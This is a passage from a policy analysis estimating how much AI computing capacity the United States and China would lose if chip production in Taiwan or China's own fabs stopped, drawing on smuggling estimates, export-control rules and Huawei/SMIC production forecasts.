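After one year of the low case, the United States has about 11.5 million fewer H100e (0.9 × 0.9 × 14 million) than the 37 million it would otherwise have had, a shortfall of 31%.

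| American shortfall if Taiwanese supply stops | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cut begins in mid-2026, after one year | 31% | 62% |
| Cut begins in mid-2026, after two years | 40% | 76% |
| Cut begins in 2028, after one year | 21% | 50% |
| Cut begins in 2028, after two years | 27% | 62% |

Most of the gap between the low and high cases comes from growth in deliveries. In the low case, assuming that every delivery stops and none is replaced raises the one-year shortfall from 31% to 38%. Using the larger flow alone instead raises it to 50%. The size of the shortfall therefore depends more on how many accelerators the United States would have received than on whether Taiwan handles 90% or 99% of them.

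The high case may be too high for 2026, because TSMC's packaging plan implies about 40% more wafers a year. The rest of a 2.6-fold increase would have to come from more powerful chips and better use of each wafer. But if the stock did grow 2.6-fold in both years, the two-year shortfall would reach 85%.

The estimates for 2028 add Arizona's planned output. If the first two fabs meet the 2022 plan, they will make about 50,000 wafers a month, while TSMC plans to package 260,000. The fabs' wafers contain only processor dies, but a packaging wafer holds processors and memory together, so filling one takes less than a full wafer of dies. The high case assumes it takes a full wafer, which means Arizona could supply 19% of the dies. The low case assumes it takes half, which raises Arizona's share to 38%. Both cases keep the earlier ratio of flow to stock so that only Arizona's effect changes, and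 the low case also keeps its replacement rates.

Both cases assume, optimistically, that Arizona's fabs stop making phone chips and make only accelerators, that the chips on order suit the fabs' processes, and that packagers outside Taiwan can finish every die. Amkor's packaging plant will be in its first year of production in 2028. If it opens late or has little capacity, the 2028 shortfalls would be about as large as those in 2026.

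Assuming the first Arizona fab accounts for half of the two-fab plan, it makes about 25,000 wafers a month, equal to 19% of TSMC's current packaging capacity of 130,000. Arizona's potential share of the dies hardly changes between 2026 and 2028, because Taiwan's packaging capacity doubles along with Arizona's wafer output. The main gain for the United States by 2028 is the ability to package the dies it makes, so for AI the packaging plants may matter more than the next fab.

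### Whether the installed chips make the loss bearable

All these shortfalls are relative to the size the American program was expected to reach, and its existing chips would keep working. After a year without chips from Taiwan, it would still have between 23 and 26 million H100e, roughly eight times the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms can use today. That is enough to keep current models running and train new ones, especially if owners drop their least valuable work first.

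The objection is strong against any claim that the American program would collapse, but weaker if the program needs to grow. The United States had perhaps 9 million H100e in mid-2025, and its companies have planned data centers and models on the assumption that computing capacity will keep growing. Without new chips, a firm could train a much larger model only by taking capacity from its paying customers or from another firm.

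The loss would be larger measured by capacity to run models than measured in H100e. Worldwide capacity on Epoch AI's inference index grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If American capacity on that index were set to grow at the same rate over the next year, losing every delivery that year would leave it 78% below what it would have been, compared with 62% in H100e.

Chips also fail, which the formula does not account for. If a tenth of the American stock failed each year and nobody could replace the failed chips, 23 million H100e would shrink to less than 19 million after two years. Owners could slow the decline by taking parts from broken servers, but not reverse it.

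The United States would therefore suffer modest harm from a blockade of several months, mostly delayed projects, because it could keep using the chips it has already installed. If Taiwan were occupied, those chips would give the United States perhaps two or three years to expand production in Arizona and elsewhere, but during that time the American AI program would grow little and its chips would age.

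## Chinese dependence on foreign chips: bought, smuggled and rented

Chinese firms would also lose new chips if TSMC's plants in Taiwan stopped. TSMC makes the H200, the best Nvidia accelerator that Washington has let China buy, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* points out. TSMC also makes the newer Nvidia chips that Chinese firms smuggle in or rent abroad.

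ChinaTalk reached its estimate of 2.8 million H100e by adding up four sources.

| Source of China's computing power | H100e | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rentals abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

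Foreign chips are therefore about 68% of the total, or 50% without rentals. Using Epoch AI's higher smuggling figure of 660,000 instead of ChinaTalk's raises these shares only to 70% and 55%.

The shares probably understate how much China's best models owe to foreign chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Buyers would hardly pay that much if a Chinese chip did the same job. ChinaTalk also had to use advertised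 speeds in its count, and it doubts that Chinese accelerators always reach them.

### How many chips are smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling with two models. One estimates how many chips are diverted from the legal supply chain outside China, and the other estimates how many are then resold to users inside China. Both models describe the same chips, so their results should roughly agree, and adding them together would count chips twice.

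The diversion model starts with allegations from indictments and newspaper investigations, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. No court has yet established how many of these chips reached China. Epoch therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China.

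The model then scales up the result to account for undiscovered smuggling. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of all smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its 90% range for the detection rate is 10% to 80%, although the upper end is 60% in a note in the same report.

The assumed detection rate, meaning the share of smuggling that investigators have found, produces most of the uncertainty. The model's median estimate is 530,000 H100e, which at a detection rate of 25% corresponds to a little over 130,000 H100e of smuggling that is both known and real. The same 130,000 would imply a total of about 1.3 million if investigators had found only 10% of the smuggling, and about 165,000 if they had found 80%. Epoch's range for the whole model, 180,000 to 1.6 million, is only slightly wider.

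In its resale model, Epoch multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters for two American newspapers found between 70 and 100 vendors in 2024, and Epoch's range for that year is 38 to 150. Sales per vendor are much less certain, and Epoch uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds roughly a fifth for chips that users obtained outside this market. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

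Epoch averages the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model, and estimates 660,000 H100e with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the models' errors are independent. They may not be, because both models rely on what a small group of reporters and prosecutors happened to find.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is lower than Epoch's but well within its range. Epoch's is higher because it counts more chips and assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Evidence is so scarce that the Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

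Trade statistics provide a partial check on the alleged cases. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price of the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of these servers are probably already in the list of alleged cases, so the gap is better evidence that large shipments reached China than that the total should be higher.

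### Huawei chips with Taiwanese dies

Some of the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese companies also came from Taiwan. American rules have kept Huawei from ordering advanced chips at TSMC since 2020, but an intermediary ordered dies there and passed them on for use in Huawei's Ascend processors. The best public count, more than 2 million dies, comes from government officials cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

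That is enough for nearly every Ascend in ChinaTalk's estimate. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of the 910B, which has one processor die, and 650,000 of the 910C, which has two, for a total of 1.9 million dies. SMIC made some of them, so some of TSMC's 2 million must have been spoiled in packaging or put into storage. If TSMC made half of the dies in use, foreign plants would account for about 80% of China's computing power instead of 68%, or 93% if it made all of them.

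A strike on Taiwan would not affect these dies, but they make Huawei's past sales a poor guide to how many chips China can make without TSMC. Huawei may find it harder to repeat the purchase. New American rules of November 2026 require foundries to treat most advanced chips from Chinese designers as restricted AI chips unless the designer has American approval, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The same requirement applies to chips from designers in five other countries where Washington sees a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia.

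### Legal sales

Legal sales require the consent of two governments, which have rarely given it at the same time. In October 2022 Washington barred the A100, then Nvidia's main accelerator in China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but about the same arithmetic speed as the originals. Washington barred these a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a license for the H20. It relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. The H20 still makes up nearly half of the computing power that China has bought legally, and the H800, on sale for only a year, makes up a quarter.

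The H200 had a similar history. President Trump agreed to let China buy it in December 2025, and the Federal Register (2026) published the conditions in January. Nvidia may send China at most half as many H200s as it ships to customers in the United States. It must also show that the Chinese orders won't take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. If an accident or a war cut TSMC's output, Chinese buyers would be supplied last under these conditions.

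Chinese companies received far fewer chips than Washington approved. From December 2025 to May 2026, Washington licensed nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD accelerators for them, according to congressional data reported in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reported that Nvidia had not yet delivered any H200s under the new licenses. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the internet company Tencent received the first ones in August. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and Beijing had not yet admitted about 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong, according to CNA.

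Nvidia's accounts are consistent with the small number of deliveries. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports licensed sales to China of $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October. At the unofficial price of a year earlier, about $37,500 per chip, that would buy about 64,000 H200s. The reported stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with the accounts. It would be worth more than $22 billion at the same price, so either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters or it hasn't sold the chips yet. The stock figure comes from two unnamed people and may be wrong.

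If the figure is right, the stock is equivalent to about 600,000 H100e, since an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. If Beijing let the chips in, computing power inside China would rise by a third. Beijing has held back because it wants Chinese firms to rely less on American technology. In July, officials were reportedly prepared to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training only, and wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips. Engadget reports that the government also worries about hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips must pass through the United States so that Washington can collect 25% of the price. China is giving up capacity now to be less vulnerable later, and this will work only if its own fabs can expand.

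ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer Alibaba have also placed orders worth over $35 billion for more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with American rules. If each card were only as fast as an H20, the orders would add about 450,000 H100e.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China but gave no reason. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had been the loudest advocate of selling to China, had resigned the week before. He returned to the job 11 days after resigning, so the halt may not last.

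### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese firms can use chips abroad by owning them through a foreign subsidiary or by renting them from another company. Since November 2023, subsidiaries have needed an American license to buy advanced chips. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published a clarification of this requirement that reports mistook for a new rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that exporters had asked whether the requirement still applied, because the department had announced a year earlier that it would not enforce a broader rule covering the same chips. The confusion may have let many purchases through. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026)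 relays a claim that Chinese subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in this way. The guidance did not require data centers to switch off chips they already had.

Renting, however, was generally legal, and by ChinaTalk's estimate it became China's largest source of computing power, at 1,026,000 H100e. This estimate is also the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk added up known and suspected clusters, most of them in Southeast Asia, and then applied a multiplier for those it had missed. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that rentals provide 24% of China's computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. That is about the share implied by the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest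 share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60% to what China has, which would make rentals at least 37% of the total. A reasonable range for the rented share is a quarter to three-eighths.

Losing access to rented chips abroad would probably hurt Chinese firms' model training as well as their commercial services. Mint reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, which rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, build advanced models as well as running commercial services. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese firms probably can't train large models on rented chips because of the delay in sending data between China and the data center. A reader of the article objected that this delay hardly matters for training, and seems to be right, since the chips exchange data constantly with others in the same cluster, while the engineers who started the job can be thousands of kilometers away. The reader considered China's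 limits on sending user data abroad a bigger obstacle.

The US government can now cut Chinese companies off from the chips they rent. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a data center anywhere in the world needs an American license to give a company with a Chinese parent access to more than a set amount of computing power from restricted chips. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also applies to chips already installed. Operators that served Chinese customers before the rule was published have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or stop serving those customers. An operator that does neither risks fines, criminal charges or being put on a trade blacklist.

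The rule exempts chips that a company uses only for recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. The limit applies to each data center or group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts in several unconnected places. That would be enough to run many models but not to train the largest. Enforcement is also uncertain. The United States had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, only one of them in Southeast Asia. It plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and hopes for 65 a year later. In December 2025, according to an indictment, one of these officers went to a warehouse to inspect a company's servers and was shown dummies with the stickers from the real ones.

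Even so, the rule had effects within days. The Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-center operator that serves Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase the day after the rule began. The cloud company Aolani, whose main customer is ByteDance, wants American firms to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Some operators with only Chinese customers may respond by smuggling their chips into China, which would move that computing power from the rented to the smuggled category in ChinaTalk's table.

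The interim rule is open to comment until January 19, 2027, and a later administration could withdraw it. Congress may make withdrawal harder. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. Beijing has threatened countermeasures but is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. On November 24, Beijing extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals used in chips, though it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse.

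### What a strike would take and what a law would take

If Taiwan's plants stopped, the roughly 1.8 million H100e inside China would keep working. They would be harder to maintain than chips in the United States, because Nvidia won't service clusters of smuggled ones. If a tenth of China's stock failed each year and wasn't replaced, fewer than 1.5 million H100e would be left after two years.

Smuggling would shrink as new chips ran out. Smugglers could still get some from warehouses and data centers abroad, but they would be competing with American firms that had just lost nearly all their own deliveries. Those firms would also want the clusters that Chinese companies rent. A Malaysian researcher quoted by Mint believes that only American companies have enough demand to replace the Chinese customers. China could therefore lose rented chips to higher bidders even if Washington did nothing.

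A legal ban on rentals would reduce China's computing power much faster than a loss of production would. It would remove up to 36% of that power at once by ChinaTalk's figures, and 24% by the Institute for Progress's. If China were adding 700,000 H100e a year from other sources, it would take about a year and a half to replace a million rented H100e.

### China's shortfall if Taiwan's plants stop

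The formula used for the United States also works for China, but the result depends heavily on whether the November rule holds. The first case assumes that the rule holds and China has already lost its rented chips, leaving a stock of 1.8 million H100e. It also assumes that smuggling adds 300,000 a year, close to ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025, and that Chinese production adds 400,000. The second case assumes that the rule fails and rentals keep growing, with a stock of 2.8 million. In this case, smuggling adds 480,000 a year, which is Epoch's estimate for 2025, and Chinese production adds 155,000.

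The Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, as cited by Feith in a piece for the Hudson Institute. Both production figures come from this forecast. They are based on a ratio of 2.5 H100s per B300 and exclude smaller Chinese producers.

The figure for rental growth is the least reliable. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in sales next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the price of the Supermicro servers, $44 billion would buy about 2.5 million H100e. The second case assumes that Chinese firms would have rented all of this capacity, which is probably too high because some of the chips would have gone to other customers in the five countries that now need licenses.

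In both cases, smuggling and new rentals stop completely when Taiwan's chip production does, while Chinese production continues. The last two rows of the table assume that Beijing also admits the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

| Chinese shortfall if Taiwanese supply stops | Rentals already cut off | Rentals still growing |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 12% | 50% |
| After two years | 19% | 66% |
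| After one year, with the Hong Kong chips | 0% | 40% |
| After two years, with the Hong Kong chips | 0% | 59% |

The American shortfall was 31 to 62% after one year and 40 to 76% after two. China would lose a much smaller share than the United States if the November rule holds, but a comparable share if it fails, because Chinese firms would then depend on new chips from Taiwan almost as heavily as American firms do. Other assumptions matter less. With rentals cut off, using the higher smuggling figure and the lower production figure would raise China's one-year shortfall from 12% to 20%.

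In either case, the United States would lose far more in absolute terms. After a year it would be short by at least 11.5 million H100e, compared with 0.3 to 3 million for China.

A stockpile can do a lot for a small program. The Hong Kong chips would make up for two years of lost smuggling in the first case, if they exist in the reported number and Beijing moved them to the mainland. The same number of chips would cover less than three weeks of American deliveries.

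China would do worst if its firms kept renting more chips and Washington cut them off only after Taiwan's plants had stopped. After a year, it would have about 2 million H100e instead of the 5.9 million it expected. That 67% shortfall is larger than the high estimate for the United States. By enforcing the rule now, Washington reduces China's computing power in peacetime but leaves it with less to lose in a war over Taiwan.

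## Chinese dependence on SMIC and Huawei's Ascend chips

China's own fabs kept running in both Taiwan cases, but a war or a disaster could stop them too. They make the only accelerators whose sale to China Washington cannot block. If the fabs stopped, China would lose little computing power at first because their output is so small, but American controls on chipmaking machines would make them very slow to replace. China's sensitivity to this loss is therefore low and its vulnerability is high.

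### How SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips

Lithography machines print with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs over $100 million. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* says that Washington began urging the Netherlands in 2018 to restrict sales of EUV machines to SMIC, which would otherwise have acquired its first one in 2019. SMIC instead uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers.

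Engineers use multi-patterning to print details too fine for a single DUV exposure. They split the pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares this to layering several simple stencils to make a detailed picture. SMIC reached 7 nanometers this way in 2022. Every extra exposure takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the ones before it, which raises both the cost of each wafer and the share of its dies that have faults.

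SMIC has kept improving the method. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made with N+3, SMIC's latest process in mass production. N+3 packs transistors more densely than SMIC's earlier processes but is still well behind foreign processes in energy efficiency. According to Epoch AI, it fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next accelerator.

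The share of dies that work, called the yield, matters even more for output. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates of 5 to 20% for Huawei's Ascends and probably 60 to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwells. Accelerators have lower yields than phone chips because their larger dies are more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially with area. In Epoch AI's example, a process with a 70% yield on phone dies of 137 square millimeters would have a 12% yield on dies of 800 square millimeters.

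By the same calculation, the yield would be about 18% for the 665-square-millimeter dies of Huawei's Ascend 910C and about 35% for the dies of its successor, the Ascend 950, which measure about 400 square millimeters. Huawei probably made the dies smaller to get this higher yield, which doubles the working silicon from each wafer. However, the 950 is slower, worth about 0.5 H100e compared with about 0.8 for the 910C.

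Evidence that SMIC makes accelerators in large numbers is still indirect. Up to October 2025, every known teardown of an Ascend chip had found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and IFP thought China might not yet have made the chips in volume by itself. The Ascend 950 should rely much more on SMIC.

### Why memory limits the Ascend

In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on CXMT, a company founded in 2016. SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM* calls CXMT China's leading DRAM maker.

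CXMT has only begun to make HBM. It used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so most of the growth in 2026 will come too late for that year's accelerators.

Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950DT has HBM, while the 950PR has the same processor with slower, more plentiful memory. The 950PR handles the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the prompt. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic but is less demanding on memory than writing the answer. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production in 2026, with computing power calculated from Epoch's chip speeds and total.

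| Chip | Source of its memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably CXMT, slower memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Chips with Chinese memory of either kind therefore provide about 57% of the computing power, and chips with Chinese HBM provide only 14%. Epoch projects that Huawei may make only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028, but this counts only chips with Chinese HBM. The projection is better read as a minimum than as a forecast, because Huawei could keep using slower memory or smuggling HBM.

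Some analysts instead blame limited fab capacity. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a House committee, named advanced fab capacity as China's main short-term bottleneck. Liang and Li (2026) describe 15 chip designers competing for SMIC's 7nm production lines. TrendForce lists both wafer and HBM supply as limits.

A rough calculation suggests that memory is what limits Huawei's production. At a yield of 35%, a wafer gives about 50 good dies for the Ascend 950, and each chip needs two. The 1.07 million chips that Epoch expects would then take about 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts China's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and describes 20,000 a month as enough for the Ascends. Chan's much lower figure of 20,000 wafers a year is probably a monthly figure, because 20,000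 a year wouldn't be enough for half of the 950s that Epoch expects.

Other chips take up the remaining production lines. Huawei has sold more than 100 million devices with its Kirin processors since August 2023, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. At the yield in Epoch's example, those processors would have taken about 8,000 wafers a month, more than twice as many as the Ascend 950. Cambricon, Huawei's largest rival in accelerators, plans to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026. Wafers may well be the tighter limit for smaller designers like Cambricon, which don't have Huawei's influence over the foundries.

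If memory limits Ascend production, China could lose a large part of SMIC's advanced capacity without making fewer Ascends, provided that Beijing gave them priority over phones. Losing CXMT would cut production at once, because most of the Ascends planned for 2026 probably use its memory, and the only other Chinese supplier of HBM in Epoch's model, XMC, makes a tenth as much.

### Three estimates in three units

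Forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 seem to disagree more than they do, because each counts in a different unit.

| Forecast for 2026 | As published | Converted to H100e | Published comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, low end (from SemiAnalysis) | 62,000 B300-equivalents | 245,000 | 0.9% of American output |
| CNAS average | 390,000 H200-equivalents | 390,000 | none |
| IFP, high end (from Bloomberg) | 160,000 B300-equivalents | 630,000 | 2.3% of American output |
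| Epoch AI | 1.5 million Ascends | 880,000 | under 4% of Nvidia's output |

The CNAS figure comes from *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the figure needs no conversion.

The B300 is harder to convert to H100e. The calculations for a stop in Taiwan counted it as 2.5 H100s, the ratio of the two chips' 8-bit speeds. IFP counts it as nearly four H100s, apparently because it uses the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, and as five Ascend 910Cs. IFP's forecast of Chinese production is therefore equivalent to between 310,000 and 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 245,000 to 630,000 H100e. The earlier figures of 155,000 and 400,000 H100e were too low, but correcting them reduces China's one-year shortfall after a stop in Taiwan by only about one percentage point.

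The choice of unit also affects the percentages. If all 6.89 million B300-equivalents that IFP expects from American firms were B300s, they would equal about 17 million H100e by 8-bit speed. Huawei's share would then be 1.4 to 3.7%, and the top of that range almost matches Epoch's estimate. The true share is a little lower because some of the American chips have no faster 4-bit mode. The rest of the disagreement over volume probably comes from the 950PR, which Huawei introduced after IFP published its forecast.

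All these forecasts rest on estimates of factory capacity, and some of the people who quote them have an interest in how high or low those estimates are. In a report obtained by The Wire China, Nvidia warned the American government that Huawei could "satisfy global AI chip demand" if Nvidia stayed out of China, and estimated that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that China could make only 200,000 advanced chips that year. The figures may differ partly because many of Huawei's chips that year contained dies made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company.

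Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even under generous assumptions about its output. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 2 million accelerators in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and found that their total computing power would equal only 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second. Depending on the estimate of American deliveries, the United States receives as much computing power every nine to 23 days as Epoch expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

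Comparing chips by arithmetic speed understates how useful the Ascends are for running models. Measured by memory bandwidth, the chips that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM equal 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, about three times their share when measured by arithmetic speed. The Ascends have worked less well for training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on them, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Losing SMIC would therefore affect the services that Chinese firms offer more than their ability to train the next model.

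### Results and plans in late 2026

SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026). The figure is little evidence of accelerator output, because co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the better-than-expected result to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which mostly use older processes. The near-full use of SMIC's fabs is more relevant, because it leaves the company few idle lines to take over work from a damaged plant. Zhao expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028.

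Other Chinese companies besides SMIC have advanced lines. Chan names Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, and a network of foundries linked to Huawei. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, mentions dozens of fabs that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei. If these plants reach high volume, the loss of SMIC alone would do less harm. But they all need the same kinds of foreign machines, which would be no easier to replace if production were spread over more plants.

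Huawei's plans will increase its need for Chinese wafers. It wants each of the next two Ascend generations to double performance. SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuitry, which it calls LogicFolding. In 2026 it said the first phone chip made this way was in mass production. The first stacked Ascend will not follow until 2030, because large stacked dies have very low yields. At a 12% yield for 800-square-millimeter dies, only about 1% of untested pairs would contain two working dies.

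Memory may limit Ascend production for less time than Epoch expects. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates that Chinese high-bandwidth memory is one generation behind and could catch up in 2028, whereas Epoch puts the gap at two generations. Futurum offers less evidence, but if it is right, processor dies will become the scarce part, and every wafer SMIC lost would then mean fewer Ascends.

### How long replacement would take

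A new fab needs many immersion DUV machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. China can still buy some of its equipment abroad. Feith complains that it imports enormous quantities of chipmaking machinery, partly from Dutch and Japanese suppliers and partly from American firms that ship from other countries. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would push the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the American restrictions, and IFP wants a complete ban on immersion machines. Even without a new law, exporting countries would probably stop selling to China within days if a war over Taiwan began.

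China's own lithography machines are not ready to replace foreign ones. In November 2026 the toolmaker SMEE displayed a model of a new lithography machine and claimed that its machines had helped process more than 10 million wafers. But the new machine is a dry one, and making advanced accelerators requires immersion lithography. SMIC has begun testing the first Chinese immersion machine. A laboratory in Shenzhen has also built an EUV prototype, but Chan expects it to take years to reach commercial use, and Epoch expects no Chinese breakthrough in advanced lithography before 2030.

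If suppliers kept selling equipment to China, replacing a lost Chinese fab might take two to four years, as it would in Taiwan. If they stopped, China would first have to build its own immersion lithography machines in quantity. A machine still being tested in 2026 is unlikely to equip a large new fab before the end of the decade.

China could shorten the wait by taking immersion machines from plants that make older chips. SMIC's 7-nanometer process runs on the same class of machine, and a government that put AI first would accept fewer chips for cars and appliances. Engineers would still have to install the machines and tune them for the new process, probably without the manufacturers' help. If the machines at those plants had survived, this might restore part of the output after a year or two.

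### If only China's fabs stopped

In this scenario, every advanced Chinese fab stops while Taiwan keeps producing, and nothing replaces the lost chips. The calculation again assumes a China without rentals, with a stock of 1.8 million H100e and 300,000 smuggled in each year. For Chinese production, the low case uses IFP's low figure of 245,000 and the high case uses Epoch's 880,000. The high case assumes that CXMT's growth makes up for the end of the HBM stockpile.

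| Chinese shortfall, with rentals already cut off | Low Chinese production | High Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese fabs stop, after one year | 10% | 30% |
| Chinese fabs stop, after two years | 17% | 42% |
| Taiwan stops, after one year | 13% | 10% |
| Taiwan stops, after two years | 21% | 14% |
| Both stop, after one year | 23% | 40% |
| Both stop, after two years | 38% | 57% |

As China makes more of its own chips, its potential losses shift from fabs in Taiwan to fabs at home. IFP cites an estimate from the investment firm Bernstein that smaller Chinese designers make half as much as Huawei. Including them would raise the one-year loss in the high case from 30% to 39%. If the American rule against rentals fails and rentals keep growing, the loss from the Chinese fabs is only 4 to 13% after a year.

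Imports could fill much of the gap. IFP reports that Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026 before it paused to wait for Beijing's approval. Those chips have as much computing power as the low estimate of Huawei's output for the whole year. Admitting the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would eliminate the first-year loss in the low case and reduce it from 30% to 9% in the high case. Chinese developers would have little reason to object to the substitution, since the H200 is faster than any Ascend.

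Washington would have to agree to any further sales, though, and it would know that China had no other source. It could refuse, or set conditions that Beijing would reject today. While SMIC is running, China loses some speed and quality if the United States refuses to sell. Without SMIC, a refusal could stop the growth of computing power in China, apart from what smuggled chips added.

### If Taiwan had already stopped

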